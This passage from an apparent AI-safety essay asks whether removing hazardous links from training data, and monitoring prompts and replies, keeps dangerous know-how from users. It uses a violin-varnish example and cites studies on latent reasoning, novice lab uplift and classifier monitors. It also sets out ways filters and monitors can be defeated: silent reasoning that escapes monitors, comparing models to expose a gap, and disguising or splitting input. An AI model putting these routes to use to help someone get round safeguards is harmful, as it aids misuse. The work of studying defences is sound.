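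The two abilities overlap when other facts imply the missing link, as in the family example from Wu and colleagues. A model's skill at combining facts can therefore undermine a filter only if the remaining facts together imply the removed link.

### How well models combine facts

Researchers mostly test latent multi-hop reasoning, or combining several stored facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In one two-hop question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. It has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer immediately.

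*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports poor early results. Models that had learned pairs of invented facts from separate documents did no better than chance when they had to combine the two facts silently, but they succeeded when they could write out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that silent reasoning takes a lot of practice. On their larger dataset, 20,000 practice questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many.

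Size also helps models make inferences. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model could state a person's year of birth almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing when the question required one extra step. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent accuracy on those questions.

Leading models do much better than these experiments suggest. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions about real facts without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death 128 times out of 128. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* written steps, a 2026 post, reports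 that GPT-6 Astra is much better at this kind of reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol but still does badly on some of the questions.

The remaining limits on silent reasoning do little to protect a filter, because the violin maker can let the model write out its working. They matter more for a monitor. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that developers and monitors could not easily follow a model that reasons extensively without writing anything down. A monitor can spot a written derivation of a missing link before the user gets the answer, but it sees only the answer if the model derives the link silently.

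### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In out-of-context reasoning, a model combines facts spread across its training data to infer something never stated there. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Connecting the Dots* to learn whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact from hints after a developer had removed every explicit statement of it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on harmless examples that each revealed very little about a hidden fact, then asked about that fact without showing the models any of the examples or letting them reason in writing.

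In one task, the researchers replaced the names of five large cities with labels such as "City 50337". Each labelled city had about 5,000 training examples, which gave only its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some error added to the distances. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which city a label stood for, it was right 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers offered it the typical foods of the right country and of neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent.

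The other four tasks hid more abstract facts.

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities correctly separated coins with a 70 and an 80 per cent chance of heads in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | GPT-3.5 could state most of the simple formulas, but struggled with more complex ones |
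| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several unknown digits, each 0 or 1, was odd or even | Each digit | GPT-3.5 gave the correct digit a probability of 80 per cent on average |

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from many separate examples. Each flip was in its own example, and telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

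Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences. They had also built each training set around the hidden fact, whereas the hints in ordinary training data are scattered among irrelevant documents. But they suggest that the variety of ordinary data might help a model make the inference. Their models are more than two years old, so the failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could do today.

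The successes are more informative because they show what a model needs to infer a missing fact. Several distances and a map are enough to identify a city, so the answer was already in the data. GPT-3.5 had also learned about Paris before the experiment and only had to match a label to it. A model could infer the varnish's temperature in the same way only if the remaining text contained enough remarks about undercooked and overcooked mixtures to determine it.

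In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related skill, working out the best explanation for an observation. They taught GPT-4o and a smaller model about three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the models typical replies from a chatbot and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two. It became less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's replies.

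Here too, the name the model needed was already in its training data. By contrast, the name of the varnish's additive (Z) appears in no other context, so once the filter has removed every copy, the model has no name to match to a description of what the additive does to the varnish. If the additive were a common substance, a model might identify it from that description, because its name would still appear elsewhere in the data.

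A developer can separate names from descriptions in the training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so that the model cannot attach facts to them. A filter could replace the additive's name in the same way and leave the rest of each page intact. The violin maker would then learn what the additive does but not the name needed to buy it.

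### What filtered models have worked out for themselves

A more direct test is to leave some knowledge out of a model's training data and see how much of it the model learns anyway. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with chess. When a player's king is in check, the rules allow only moves that end the check. The researchers trained small models on games in which no check ever occurred, then gave them positions from other games in which the king was in check.

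The filtered models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games. They had therefore learned to judge which reply was best almost as well as the ordinary models, from games that contained no such replies.

The filtered models were much worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions, comparing the same two moves in both, where one move was legal in the first position and the other in the second. The largest filtered model preferred the legal move in both positions in 78 per cent of pairs, and the smallest in 65 per cent, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for models trained on ordinary games. In a related experiment, a model was trained on games that included checks, but not on predicting the replies to them. It gave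 48 per cent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary model.

Marosi and Antal also compared the real rule with an arbitrary one, made by scrambling the correct moves in a fixed pattern. A new model needed about the same amount of data to learn either rule, but a model that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. They saw the same effect with capital cities in a model with 7 billion parameters. Late in training, teaching it a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as much text as teaching it the real list.

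General knowledge therefore gives a model a large head start on facts that fit in with everything else, and a much smaller one on arbitrary facts. However, the capitals experiment was not a complete filter. The researchers only stopped training the model to predict the capitals' names, and its input still included the sentences that named them. And a rule of chess affects thousands of games, while a cooking temperature may affect nothing else in the training data.

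Two other studies from 2026 removed individual facts, with less clear results. *Under the Influence* compared ordinary models with models trained after a filter had removed the text supporting certain facts. The filter made surprisingly little difference. A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens lost only 52 facts, and one trained on Wikipedia lost only 261. By contrast, filtering out examples of a grammatical construction usually reduced accuracy on that construction to chance or below.

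The results don't show that the models had rebuilt the facts, because the unfiltered Wikipedia model got only 13.4 per cent of the full test right and so had few facts to lose. The filtered models did better on some questions, which suggests that the multiple-choice format affected the results. Some supporting text may also have got through the filter.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested how much text a filter has to remove to keep a model from seeing a fact in Persian. Deleting the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer was not enough, because the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. It got some of those same facts wrong in English, so it probably had not carried them over from English text. Deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject worked better, but removed 8.5 per cent of the Persian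 text. Deleting nearly as much text at random did not have the same effect.

Clues to a fact can therefore remain in sentences that never state it. To hide the varnish's temperature, a developer might have to delete every mention of the varnish, not just the sentences that give it. That would remove much of what the developer hoped to keep by filtering out only one link.

### Which links a model can derive

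These results suggest a rough way to sort links by how easily a model could infer them.

| Kind of link | Varnish example | Can a capable model infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of established theory | The temperature, if chemistry predicted it | Yes, if it can do the calculation |
| Consequence of other recorded facts | The resin, if one page says that a certain chapel burned the same resin as incense and another names the chapel's incense | Yes, if it has learned those facts |
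| One of a limited number of known options | The resin, if it is in a standard catalogue | It can guess, and each clue improves the guess |
| Measured value that theory does not predict | The temperature | Only roughly, from statements that put limits on it |
| Arbitrary name | The additive | No, unless it has read the name elsewhere |

The application technique (Y) does not clearly belong to any of these groups. A model trained on how liquids dry could probably suggest a sensible way to apply varnish, but it might miss the detail that violin makers found by trial and error.

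A developer should not treat a link that follows from theory as safe just because a person would find it hard to derive. However, the model can derive the link only if it knows what to calculate. An amateur violin maker may not know which quantity is missing, and laboratory chemistry is often hard to predict from theory. Calculation also cannot supply a value that the theory does not determine.

Even after a measured value is removed, pages that give its limits can still make it easier to guess. Suppose the right temperature could be anywhere between 100 and 300 degrees, and the violin maker has to find the correct five-degree band. There are 40 bands, so a random guess has a 2.5 per cent chance of being right. If separate pages still show that the mixture stays sticky when cooked at 160 degrees and burns at 200, only 8 bands remain, and the chance rises to 12.5 per cent.

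The violin maker can also repeat the experiment. If a failed batch shows whether the temperature was too low or too high, they can start in the middle and rule out about half of the remaining bands each time. That takes at most six batches without the two clues and four with them. If a failed batch gives no hint of what went wrong, they have to try the bands one by one, which takes about 20 batches on average without the clues and between four and five with them.

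A link that is nearly impossible to infer may still be quick to rediscover by trial and error. Removing a measured value is most useful when each attempt is expensive or slow and a failure does not reveal which way to adjust. Otherwise, people can soon recover the value, as the violin maker could in an afternoon with some resin.

### Testing whether a link can be inferred

Sorting links by kind relies on judgement, so a developer should test the result if possible. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, which is to retrain a model without a particular article and then compare the probability the model gives to a correct answer from that article with the probability it gives to plausible wrong answers. The paper classifies the fact as "inferred" if the correct answer is more probable and as "unique" if it is not.

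A developer could apply this test to each link of a chain, but retraining a full-sized model for every link would cost far too much, and a small model may fail to infer something that a large one could. If the developer missed a copy of a link in the training data, the link would look inferable when the model had read it. The cut-off is also a poor measure of the danger. If the correct temperature is the model's second guess, the test classifies it as unique, but the violin maker needs only one extra batch to find it.

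A cheaper option is to test an existing model on similar facts that researchers published after its training data ended. The model cannot have read those facts, so any success must come from inference or luck. If it can predict newly measured cooking temperatures for other varnishes to within five degrees, filtering out the temperature for this varnish will probably achieve little. The developer can use the strongest model available, let it reason in writing and count how many guesses it needs. The test could mislead, because the new facts may be easier or harder to infer than the one that matters.

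### Hiding the facts that give a secret away

If a link turns out to be inferable, the developer can remove a different link or also remove the facts it can be inferred from. Database researchers began formalising the second option more than 30 years ago, under the name of inference control. They were studying databases in which each user can see only some of the information but might deduce something secret from it.

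*Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a company in which everyone of the same rank earns the same salary. The company keeps salaries secret but lets employees see each other's ranks. Any employee can then work out the salary of everyone who shares their rank. To prevent this, the company has to hide ranks as well.

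Often there is a choice of what to hide. Suppose a museum wants to publish a violin workshop's accounts without revealing which resin the workshop used. The accounts contain three relevant facts: the resin's price, its date of purchase and the port it came from. Someone with old price lists can identify the resin from the price and the date. Someone with shipping records can identify it from the date and the port. The price and the port together do not identify the resin. The museum estimates how much historians would lose without each fact: 2 for the price, 5 for the date and 2 for the port.

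| What the museum hides, besides the resin | Value lost | Is the resin safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The price only | 2 | No, the date and port reveal it |
| The port only | 2 | No, the price and date reveal it |
| The date only | 5 | Yes |
| The price and the port | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 9 | Yes |

Hiding the price and the port is the best choice, even though hiding the date would remove only one fact. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the best choice is NP-complete in general, by showing that it can encode the hitting-set problem. They still offered an exact method because they expected most databases to have few enough rules for a computer to check the possibilities.

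Qian, Stickel and colleagues (1993), in *Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems*, describe a program they were developing to find such leaks in a database's design and help remove them. Stickel (1994), in *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, adapted a theorem-proving method to search for the set of restrictions that would remove them at the lowest total cost.

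Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues made the problem easier in *Maximizing Sharing of Protected Information*, first presented in 1999, by looking for a solution that hides nothing unnecessarily, even if a different solution would hide less information overall. In the museum example, hiding only the date meets this standard, because publishing it would reveal the resin. Hiding the price and the port meets it too. Their method finds such a solution quickly, in time that grows at most with the square of the problem's size. The problem becomes NP-complete again if the levels of secrecy can have an arbitrary structure.

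Dawson and colleagues also warn that marking a patient's illness as top secret gives a false sense of security if the hospital's insurers already know it. A filter has the same weakness when a user already knows one of the facts the developer removed to protect the link.

### Why the method is hard to apply to language models

These methods need a list of the rules that connect one fact to another. A company knows that rank determines salary, but nobody has a complete list of the inferences a language model can make. *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem* (Chang and Moskowitz, 1998) studies a case closer to that of language models, in which the reader learns the rules from the published data. In its example, a table lists nine people's hair colour, height, weight, use of sun lotion and whether they got sunburnt. The table's owner hides whether Tony,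 who is blond and used no lotion, got burnt. Both other blond people who used no lotion got burnt, so a reader can guess that Tony did too.

The owner could prevent the guess by hiding the fact that the other two used no lotion. If the owner hid it for only one of them, the reader could still see the pattern but would have less reason to trust it. A language model learns from its data in much the same way, but the table has hundreds of millions of rows and the developer does not know which patterns the model will find.

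Wu and colleagues wrote down a full list of 48 rules for their invented families, yet they found that making a model properly forget a single relationship could require removing more than 10 facts. Wang and colleagues had no such list for the Harry Potter books, so they searched each model for facts that could support the ones they wanted to remove. In Gemma, they found 828 usable routes from the model's answers alone, and 1,376 when they also used signs of its internal activity. A separate map of the relationships in the books yielded 2,794. For Qwen, the search found 2,618 routes and the map yielded 3,197.

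Models can infer the same link by different routes, so removing a set of facts may stop one model from inferring it but not another. A database owner who discovers a new inference can hide another field, but a filter developer has to choose what to remove before the model is trained. Testing an earlier model helps, but the new one will probably be better at reasoning.

Removing a link with few supporting facts is therefore usually better than removing an inferable link and everything that supports it. Each extra fact needs its own filter, as each substitute does. This matters most for an open-weight model, because its users can copy its information about the varnish into a newer model and ask that one to work out the rest.

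## Should the link that is hardest to find in public go?

The application technique (Y) is the hardest link in the varnish chain to find in public. The argument for removing such a link is that a filtered model can still use whatever a user types in, so the filter works only against people who can't find the missing link themselves.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make this argument in general terms. They imagine a model that has completely forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats, size and stripes. A user can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing size and stripes as well would spoil what the model knows about zebras. They write the claim roughly like this:

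M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

Shumailov and colleagues argue that, with a suitable prompt, a model without the removed knowledge behaves about as the original model did. This applies whether the knowledge was unlearned or filtered out of the training data. They conclude that developers also need to screen what users type and what the model replies. They report no measurements, but they would have predicted the result of the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues.

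### Finding a link is also work

O'Brien and colleagues noted that a user who can find the right page can read it, so even an unfiltered model may help that user little.

But looking something up takes several steps. The violin maker has to realise that the choice of resin matters, find the page that names the right one, and trust it over the pages that recommend something else. A model can help with each step even if it has never seen the resin's name. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much difference that help could make.

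| What the violin maker has | Realises the resin matters | Finds the page | Trusts the right page | Ends up with the resin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| A search engine and a filtered model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| A filtered model that can search the web | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| An unfiltered model | – | – | – | 0.90 |

The filter cuts the chance of getting the resin from 0.90 to 0.50, or only to 0.68 if the model can search. The drop is limited because the filter removes the model's memory of the link but not its ability to help someone find it. A developer who compared the first row with the last would wrongly expect the chance to fall more than fivefold. The fair comparison is between an unfiltered model and a filtered one with every tool that users will have.

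There is some evidence that novices do much better with a language model than with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of on-screen biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

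These problems required much more than looking up facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from finding information. The models also often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so a person can evidently have access to the right answer and still fail to get it or believe it.

### In the training data but hard to find

The application technique is a poor target for a filter because almost nobody has written it down. A link that is missing from public text will usually be missing from the training data too, so the filter will have nothing to remove.

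This rule is most useful for the exceptions. A developer may have licensed the archive of a trade journal that few libraries hold, scanned books that nobody has put online, or copied a forum that has since closed. If the owner of the page that names the resin deletes it after the developer has collected it, the model may be the easiest place left to learn the name. Filtering the name out of the training data would then take away something that a search engine can't replace.

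A link can also be public in a form that a particular user would never find. For example, a Hungarian workshop manual might mention the cooking temperature, but only someone who reads Hungarian and knows the manual exists could look it up. A model trained on the manual could give the temperature to someone who has never heard of the manual. Filtering the manual out of the training data helps prevent this, unless the model can search in Hungarian.

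The developer can search for each candidate link on the live web, in web archives and in library catalogues. The search has to include video, since a filmed lesson might teach the application technique better than any text. The developer also has to repeat the search, because one new post can make a link easy to find.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Governments have tried for decades to keep a few facts secret while the science around them is public. In 1964, a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection such secrecy gives. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, describes the test.

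The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined later. It asked them to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified publications and unclassified help, including computer time. The "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next, and the experiment was meant to show what a small country could do without access to secrets. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Afterwards, an experienced weapons designer told the physicists that their design would have worked.

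Secrecy had therefore slowed a small, capable team but not stopped it. The physicists thought they had an advantage over the wartime scientists because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read everything published on the relevant science since 1945.

The result has limits. All three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the project report's editor doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also produced only a design and did not have to obtain nuclear material, which the National Security Archive considers the greatest barrier to building a weapon. The experiment shows that missing information may not hold back experts with years to spend, but it is weaker evidence about an amateur who gives up after a weekend.

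When the government later released the records, officials withheld both the technical content and every reference to the unclassified publications the physicists had used. Anyone could have read those publications in a library, so the officials were protecting the selection, which would have saved a reader much of the work of finding out which ones mattered. A model that can recommend the right reading provides the same kind of help, even if filtering has removed its knowledge of what the reading contains.

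### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

People often cite another case from nuclear history to argue that hiding a fact draws attention to it. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of how the country had developed the atomic bomb. A new edition, published by Princeton University Press in September, omitted one sentence about a technical difficulty that had appeared in the first printing of about 1,000 copies. The usual story is that Soviet readers noticed the omission and realised how important the sentence was.

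The first part of this story is well supported. The Russian translation, published in January 1946, appears to follow the Princeton edition but includes the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report very closely. He thought the Americans should assume the Soviets had the information.

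The second part is an inference. The translation shows that someone put the sentence back, but doesn't show that its removal made anyone take it more seriously. A British edition from 1945 also kept the sentence, so the translators could have found it without comparing the two American versions. An American government reprint included it in 1947, which suggests that the officials responsible weren't consistent about hiding it. The case does establish that removing a sentence from a later edition fails when the earlier one is still in circulation.

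A user can compare two AI models as a reader compares two editions. This makes a deliberate gap easier to spot as models improve, even if the developer never reveals what it removed. Suppose the violin maker asks a filtered model and a rival company's unfiltered model the same 300 questions about varnish. If the filtered model is weak and gets 60 other questions wrong by accident, the missing temperature is one failure among 61. If it is strong and gets only three others wrong, the temperature is one of four, and the violin maker can look up all four in an evening.

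Refusals can also reveal a link. Shumailov and colleagues warn that a model's refusal to explain a recipe may reveal to the user which recipes are dangerous. The managers of the Nth Country Experiment worried about a similar leak, so they let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. That way, nobody could reveal the right approach through a facial expression.

One ground for releasing information in the Smyth Report was that a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. A developer could apply a similar test to each link, such as whether a small team with a filtered model and a search tool could recover it within a month. This would cover both finding the link and inferring it, and would be more informative than asking whether the link is "public".

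### Whether to publish the list

A developer that publishes its list of removed links tells people what to search for, including people who never use the model. In the earlier table, a violin maker with only a search engine had a 0.4 chance of realising that the resin mattered. Seeing the resin on the list raises that chance to 1, and raises the chance of ending up with the resin from 0.16 to 0.40.

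Keeping the list secret also has drawbacks. Outside scientists can't check whether the filter removed the right link, missed copies of it, or also removed useful chemistry. They have to trust the developer that the filter even exists. Other developers can't remove the same link either.

There are several compromises, none of them perfect:

- The developer can publish how the filter works, its error rates and the general topic, and show the list itself only to a few auditors. This gives the public a reason to trust the filter but makes everyone dependent on the auditors.
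- It can hide the real links among decoys. The filter would have to remove the decoys too, since otherwise anyone could identify them by asking the model. Each decoy therefore adds to the collateral loss.
- It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the list and a random number. An auditor who sees the list later can confirm that the developer has not changed it. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the list was sensible to begin with.

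For a single link, the first option combined with a fingerprint seems best. A whole-topic filter needs less secrecy, which is an advantage for developers who want outsiders to be able to check their work.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that this expertise and the organisation needed to maintain it are the main barrier to biological weapons. A weapons scientist made a similar point in the 1960s during briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, rejecting the popular idea that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper".

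If this is right, the hardest link of a dangerous task may not be in any text. A developer who searches the training data for it will find only descriptions, and deleting those will make little difference to anyone's ability. Filtering can still help. If few people have the unwritten skill, removing a written link makes those few less likely to succeed.

The term "tacit knowledge" covers several things, and a filter can affect some more than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguish three kinds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

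| Kind of tacit knowledge | Varnish example | What a text filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: someone could write it down, but people rarely do | Waiting for a dry day before applying the second coat | Remove the few written copies |
| Somatic: it depends on practice and muscle memory | The pressure of the brush | Very little |
| Communal: it is spread across a group that works together | A workshop in which one person cooks the resin and another judges the colour | Very little |

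Jia and colleagues think people exaggerate the barrier by treating all these skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a serious obstacle, but warn biosecurity professionals against relying on a lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American students earned in 2022, and the thousands of students who enter an annual biology competition, as evidence that basic skills are within reach.

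Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills when they have teachers, equipment and fellow students, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone. The disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is largely about which skills a dangerous task requires, and a general argument about tacit knowledge can't settle that. But experiments can show how far beginners get without a teacher, and whether an AI model can take the teacher's place.

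### Trials with laboratory novices

By early 2025, models were beating biologists on written tests. A member of the team behind the main trial wrote, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests did not measure whether a model could help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

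An early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups. One group had an AI model and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The group with the model tended to do better, but ten people were too few to draw a conclusion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

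Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

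The AI group did better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a small disadvantage, no effect or a doubling.

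The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does little to show that they had no effect.

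The trial also casts some doubt on the idea that unwritten skill is the hard part. The researchers had expected one of the tasks to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the group without AI and 69 per cent of the group with AI succeeded at it. Those with AI also finished it about six days sooner. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, so video may already pass on some skills that text does not.

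### When the advice was wrong

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may struggle to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

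In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those, or 41 per cent, succeeded. The original analysis had made a lack of practical skill seem to explain most of the failures, because it recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several alternatives and later used the wrong ones.

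By this count, 31 of the 48 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked no matter how skilled they were. Some of them would probably have failed at the practical stage anyway, and those who chose a workable plan may have been more able in general. Even so, knowledge that can be written down mattered far more than it appeared to from the original figures.

This gives a rough idea of what happens when a model lacks a necessary link. The models often gave wrong advice about this choice, and people had eight weeks and the internet to correct it. About half of those who requested materials had a workable plan. The comparison with filtering is loose, because some people received correct advice and a wrong answer may hinder people more than no answer. But it suggests that a gap in a model's knowledge can stop many beginners even when they can search elsewhere.

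Such a gap can also close quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 results are therefore out of date as a measure of what current models can do for a beginner, and no later laboratory trial with novices appears to have been published.

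### When a machine supplies the skill

Laboratory automation could make some unwritten skills unnecessary. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request doesn't need to know how to do the work by hand.

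The laboratory still needed skilled people, who built it, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations covered only experiments with DNA and RNA, and the researchers did not test whether novices could use the system for anything dangerous. But Turner points out that such a laboratory lowers barriers to harmful as well as useful research.

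If a machine could apply the varnish, an amateur would no longer need the technique, only the written links. Filtering those links would then matter more, as would checks on who can use the machine. A developer that relies on an unwritten skill to protect a chain needs to track whether people can hire a machine to do that part of the work.

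## Should the link that is easiest to notice when supplied go?

The additive (Z) is the easiest link in the varnish chain for a monitor to notice, because its name appears in no other context. If the model knows the name, the violin maker can ask for a complete recipe without typing the name. If a filter has removed the name from the training data, the violin maker has to find it elsewhere and type it into the conversation, where the monitor can catch it. It matters little if finding the name takes only one web search, because the protection comes from the user having to type it.

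A monitor that reads the model's replies could catch the additive's name there too, without any filter. The filter helps when the monitor misses the name, because an unfiltered model would then give it to anyone who asked, while the user of a filtered model must already know it.

The rule only makes sense for a link that the model needs to know to help. If the additive had no effect on the rest of the recipe, the violin maker could get advice on the other three links without mentioning the additive. If the amount of additive determines how long the resin has to cook, the model can't give good advice without knowing that amount. Users may also disguise what they supply or split it up, which lowers the share a monitor catches.

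### How a monitor decides

Most monitors are classifiers that score messages and replies, much as a training data filter scores documents, and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more innocent ones.

Having a second large model read every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less because it is a very small classifier that uses numbers the deployed model already computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses both. A probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The probe can raise many false alarms because a flagged conversation goes to the second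 stage instead of being refused immediately. The second stage classifies each reply together with the message that prompted it, since a reply can look harmless out of context.

Filtering could make such a monitor worse. A probe relies on what the deployed model has learned, and a model trained without the additive's name may process it like any other unfamiliar word. Nobody appears to have measured this. The separate classifier has to recognize the link, so the developer needs to keep it in that classifier's training data or instructions after removing it from the main model's training data.

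### Why most flags are wrong

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it flags a request. If ten in a million requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of them will catch 9.5 on average.

| False alarm rate | Innocent requests flagged | Dangerous requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
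| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Before the flag, the odds are about 1 to 100,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the flag multiplies them by 950, which gives about 1 to 105. At 0.001 per cent, it multiplies them by 95,000, which makes them almost even. Perfect detection would hardly change either result, so the false alarm rate matters far more here.

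If a monitor flags every mention of one link, its false alarm rate is roughly the share of innocent requests that mention that link. A monitor for "180 degrees" would mostly flag cooking questions. The additive's name is much more distinctive, but it would still cause many false alarms if museum conservators often mention it. The best link to remove under this rule is one that innocent users hardly ever mention.

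How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag triggers. A developer can probably accept refusing one innocent request in a thousand if a flag only makes the model decline to answer. But if a flag leads to a ban or a report to the police, a system whose flags are wrong 99 times out of 100 is unacceptable without further checks.

One such check is to look at an account's whole history. NTI's *Risky Business* reports OpenAI's view that building a biological weapon would probably take repeated requests over weeks or months, which makes detection feasible. If a dangerous user makes 20 requests and the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of flagging each, the chance of at least three flags is more than 99.9 per cent. If an innocent user makes 20 requests, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least three flags is about one in a million.

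Those figures wrongly assume that the flags are independent. A conservator whose work triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another the next day. Watching for repetition also helps less with a single link than with a whole topic, because the user may need to supply the link only once.
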